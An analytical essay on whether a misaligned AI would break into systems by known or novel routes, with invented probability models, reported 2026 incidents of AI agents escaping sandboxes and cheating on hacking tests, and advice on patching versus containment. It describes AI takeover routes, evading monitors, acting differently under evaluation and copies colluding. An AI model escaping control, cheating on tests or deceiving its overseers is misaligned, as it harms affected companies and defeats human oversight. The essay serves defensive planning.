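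There is less reason to expect a new kind of attack in an attempt to take power. Attackers need new methods when defenders have blocked the old ones, and people who have never faced an AI takeover have blocked few of the routes to one. An AI that used bribery, blackmail or flattery would meet no special defence. It would be more likely to need a new method if people had given it little authority and watched it closely, because ordinary break-ins could then do damage without giving it control. If people have already put AIs in charge of factories, armies and monitoring, it could take power with the permissions it has.

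## Putting the estimate together and deciding what to defend

An AI that can run thousands of searches is more likely to find a new way in, but it has less need for one where an old password still works. Putting numbers on these two effects, even invented ones, shows how easily the estimate can shift toward either kind of attack.

### An illustration with invented inputs

Suppose a misaligned AI is trying to get into a system unnoticed and must choose between a known route and a novel one. The inputs in this example are made up, so only the way they combine matters.

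The known route works 40 per cent of the time and goes unnoticed half the time, so the AI succeeds unseen 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of the time. A novel route, once the AI has one, works 50 per cent of the time and goes unnoticed 90 per cent of the time, which gives 45 per cent. But each independent search has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. By the formula for repeated attempts, the novel route's overall chance of success after *n* searches is

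0.45 × (1 − 0.999^*n*).

| Independent searches | Known route succeeds unseen | Novel route succeeds unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4% |
| 300 | 20% | 12% |
| 588 | 20% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 20% | 43% |

An AI with 3,000 copies doesn't necessarily get 3,000 independent searches, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. If the copies are equivalent to only 300 independent searches, the novel route succeeds about 12 per cent of the time and the known route is the better option. Under the correction for overlap described earlier, a correlation of just 0.003 between copies is enough to reduce 3,000 searches to 300.

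Suppose the defender cuts the known route's success rate from 40 to 20 per cent, perhaps by cancelling old passwords. The AI would then succeed unseen by that route only 10 per cent of the time. The novel route, at 12 per cent, would again have the higher chance of succeeding unseen, although the AI is no better at finding it than before.

The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. The Claude models had an open connection and used basic methods, while OpenAI's agents, in a closed sandbox, used previously unknown flaws.

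The 0.1 per cent is the least certain input, and it can change greatly from one model to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without login credentials and had to take control of the network's research systems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all twelve. All three models came out between July and November.

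GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which would happen only about one time in twenty if its true success rate on this network were 78 per cent, so the rate is probably higher. But every run attacked the same network, and other networks may be harder or easier. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models devised new techniques and built their own tools. That is original research, but it could lead to a new instance of a known flaw as easily as to a new kind of attack. The test also had no human defenders, so it doesn't show how often a novel route would go unnoticed.

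### What the example leaves out

A real AI could search privately for a novel route and fall back on the known one if it found nothing. With 300 independent searches, it would find a novel route about 26 per cent of the time. Its overall chance of success would be 0.26 × 0.45 + 0.74 × 0.20, or about 26 per cent, which is better than either route alone. It would still use the known route about three times in four, so an AI may mostly use old methods even if it always looks for new ones first.

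The AI could also need both routes in a single attack. Suppose it needs a novel flaw to leave its sandbox and then a leaked password to enter another company. With 3,000 independent searches, the chance that both steps work is 0.43 × 0.20, or about 9 per cent. If the other company halves the chance that the password works, the total falls to about 4 per cent, even if the novel flaw remains unfixed. OpenAI's agents similarly depended on exposed credentials when they broke into Hugging Face.

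The example also leaves out the cost of searching. The thousand runs in which Carlini and colleagues looked for flaws in OpenBSD cost up to $20 each on average. At that price, the 588 searches needed to match the known route would cost about $12,000. Trying a leaked password costs almost nothing, so an AI with a small budget would do that instead. Cost may soon matter less for the newest models, though. Zorz gives the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median time also fell, from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

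### Mistakes in reading the evidence

Real figures to replace these invented inputs will have to come mostly from detected attacks. Google Project Zero, which studies zero-days, calls their detection rate a key "unknown parameter". *The State of 0-Day in-the-Wild Exploitation* (Stone, 2021), a conference talk, counts each detected zero-day as a failure for the attacker, which means the successes are missing from the record.

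In the human record, about one detected break-in in a hundred appeared to use something more novel than a new instance of a known flaw. Suppose defenders detect half of the ordinary break-ins but only a tenth of the novel ones. The 99 ordinary break-ins they detect would then represent 198 real ones, and the one novel break-in would represent 10. The true share of novel break-ins would be 10 in 208, or about 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

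Some attackers also reveal themselves. In 14 per cent of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first learned of the break-in from the attacker, and in ransomware cases the figure was 44 per cent. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid. A misaligned AI with no interest in money would not have that reason to reveal itself, so attacks like its own would be under-represented in such data.

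The same problem affects a reassuring statement by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), the NCSC discussed a recent rise in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it "has seen". The agency added that the tools are noisy and easy to detect, but that future ones may not be. It might not have seen attacks that used quieter tools.

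One sign of this mistake is that a rate jumps when attempts are checked more closely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Two earlier audits of such tasks had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all logs and 3.4 per cent of successful attempts. With the basic instructions, Kouremetis found it in 37.1 per cent of successful attempts. Differences between the models and tests may explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

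However, most of the cheating he found was familiar, such as looking up published solutions or reading the file that held the answer. Better detection revealed many more ordinary cheats. A forecaster should therefore allow for undetected novel attacks without assuming that undetected attacks are novel.

Behaviour in a test can also be mistaken for intent. AISI told the models to take over Zero Energy and switched off their safeguards against hacking. The models' success shows what they can do, but not whether they would attack a network without being told to. Instructions alone can change a result greatly. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent under Kouremetis's strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. Either figure alone might look like a fixed trait of the models.

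Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence too. ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security agency, warns in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may act differently under evaluation. A forecaster who quotes a rate of misbehaviour without describing the model's instructions, safeguards and options has probably confused behaviour with intent.

Hindsight causes a different error by making a weakness look easier to prevent than it was. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Yet when the test began, a misconfigured router still let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. On the four-grade scale this is a known weakness, and anyone who reads about it afterwards can see how to prevent it.

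A weakness can be of a familiar type and still be hard to find. People who call such a weakness obvious tend to assume that a competent team would have fixed it, so they underestimate how many remain. They are mistaken to call it obvious if nobody can point to a list written before the incident that included it. Defenders can guard against this mistake by listing the weaknesses they expect models to use before each test, then comparing the list with what the models did.

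The remaining mistake is to treat a zero-day as a new kind of attack. Most zero-days are new instances of old types of flaw. An argument makes this mistake if it uses a list of missing length checks to support the claim that AI will invent unheard-of attacks. Charrier and colleagues counted 78 zero-days for 2024 and 90 for 2025, but this rise of about 15 per cent doesn't show that attackers became more inventive. The rise is also provisional, because Google's totals may change as past incidents come to light, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (2026).

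### Closing known weaknesses

If a misaligned AI would mostly use ordinary weaknesses, defenders should spend most of their effort on removing them. The NCSC's response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), leans towards this approach. According to KBY Technologies' summary, it advises organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)", and replace internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. It also advises them to strengthen logins, keep tested backups and rehearse their incident response.

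The NCSC acknowledges that this is old advice. It thinks the newest models could possibly, perhaps probably, break into some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards. It expects openly available models to have similar abilities during 2027. But it warns against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Patching at this speed is a heavy burden. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC chief executive Richard Horne as saying that large software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. No company needs all of those fixes, but most companies were already behind on patching. In Verizon's data for 2025, organisations had fully patched only about a quarter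 of the flaws that attackers were known to use.

Updates can also break things. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to install updates by default but makes an exception for safety-critical systems. A factory that has to test each update before installing it will stay exposed for longer or have to pay for more testers.

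Thorough patching also prevents some attacks that don't exist yet. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) found that a quarter of the zero-days detected that year were closely related to flaws already made public. Better investigation and more complete fixes could potentially have prevented them. But patching does little against new combinations and new kinds of attack.

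### Limiting damage whatever the route

People who expect new attack paths want defences that work even when nobody knows how the attacker got in. The most detailed guidance of this type from 2026 comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They warn that AI agents may combine tools or actions in sequences nobody anticipated, and advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

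The agencies recommend giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task ends. They want agents isolated from one another and from important systems, to limit the damage from any one failure. They also want logs kept where the agents can't change them. Agents shouldn't be able to take high-impact actions without a person's approval, and the people who design or run the system should decide which actions count as high-impact. Several independent monitors should check the agents' reports against the system's records.

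For the sales agent, this would mean permission to read the sales database and nothing else. The customer database would be on a separate system that the agent's machine couldn't reach. If the agent found the engineer's old password, it would have nowhere to use it. If it found a flaw in the database software, it would probably gain control only of the sales data. If it lied to an employee to get access, a rule requiring a second person to confirm the request might stop it. For an attack that nobody has thought of, the company could set an alarm for the result it fears, such as thousands of customer records leaving its network.

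These measures make agents less useful. ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and should put containment ahead of efficiency. The NCSC's summary, republished by New Business, says an agent is not ready for use if its owners can't understand, monitor or contain it. Companies that follow this advice will be unable to use agents for some of the work they bought them to do.

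Human approval is especially slow. The Mythos 5 agent that published a malicious package took 1,881 actions, and a person who spent half a minute approving each one would have needed almost 16 hours. Limiting approval to high-impact actions takes much less time, but somebody has to know in advance which actions are harmful. An attack that combines steps in a new way makes this harder to know, because each step may look harmless.

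Monitoring costs money for storage and staff, and it achieves little if nobody acts on the alarms. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the Hugging Face break-in and let testing continue. The fastest run against Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack that began after an office closed could finish before it opened. Defenders can't simply hand the response to an AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that an NCSC official warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

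A second safeguard is worth much less if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of harmful actions get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5 per cent get past both, so the second monitor catches less than half of what the first one missed.

The agencies suggest having agents check one another's work, but two copies of one model may well miss the same problems, or cooperate. Using different models helps, and so does a check that involves no AI, such as a fixed limit on how many records an account can read.

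### Dividing the effort

We can also use the earlier illustration to compare the two kinds of defence. Suppose, as before, that closing known weaknesses halves the known route's chance of success. Suppose also that limiting damage doesn't change how often the AI gets in, but that half the time it gets in, by either route, it can't reach anything valuable. The table gives the AI's chance of doing harm unseen if it picks the better of its two routes.

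| Defence | 100 independent searches | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 43% |
| Close known weaknesses | 10% | 12% | 43% |
| Limit damage | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| Both | 5% | 6% | 21% |

If the AI has little capacity to search, closing known weaknesses and limiting damage are equally good defences, so the defender should start with the cheaper one. If it has a great deal of capacity, closing known weaknesses achieves nothing by itself, because the AI was already using the novel route. This comparison understates the value of patching, since many real attack paths include a known step that patching or cancelling a password would remove. It may also overstate the value of limiting damage, because a new kind of attack can break the barriers meant to contain it, as Spectre did to the barriers that operating systems put between programs.

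Some measures help against both known and unknown weaknesses. Removing an excess permission fixes a known weakness and also limits what an intruder can do after using an unknown one. Removing long-lived passwords does the same. Starting with permissions and credentials therefore makes sense on either view, and both also played a part in most of the 2026 break-ins. Official advice includes measures that apply to both kinds of attack too. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* (2026), in its guidance for network defenders, asks organisations to be able to detect and contain malicious activity. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's NCSC, in its advice on the coming wave of patches, wants organisations to reduce the impact of a breach however it starts.

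The views differ over the rest of the money. An ordinary company whose agents do office work might reasonably spend two-thirds of it on closing known weaknesses and one-third on limiting damage, because it nearly always has an easy way in somewhere, and both people and AIs will keep finding it. A developer that tests its most capable models in sandboxes should probably reverse those proportions. It has already closed many of the easy routes, its models can search for a long time, and a single escape can harm other companies. These fractions are rough judgements, not calculated results.

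An AI that already runs a factory or monitors other AIs could do great harm with the permissions it has, so neither fraction matters in that case. The first question is whether it should have those permissions at all. Reducing its authority would cost its owners whatever the AI was saving them, which could be a lot, but patching its software wouldn't be a substitute.

Any split also goes out of date quickly. The NCSC says a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably no longer holds. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and models broke into it the first time AISI used it.
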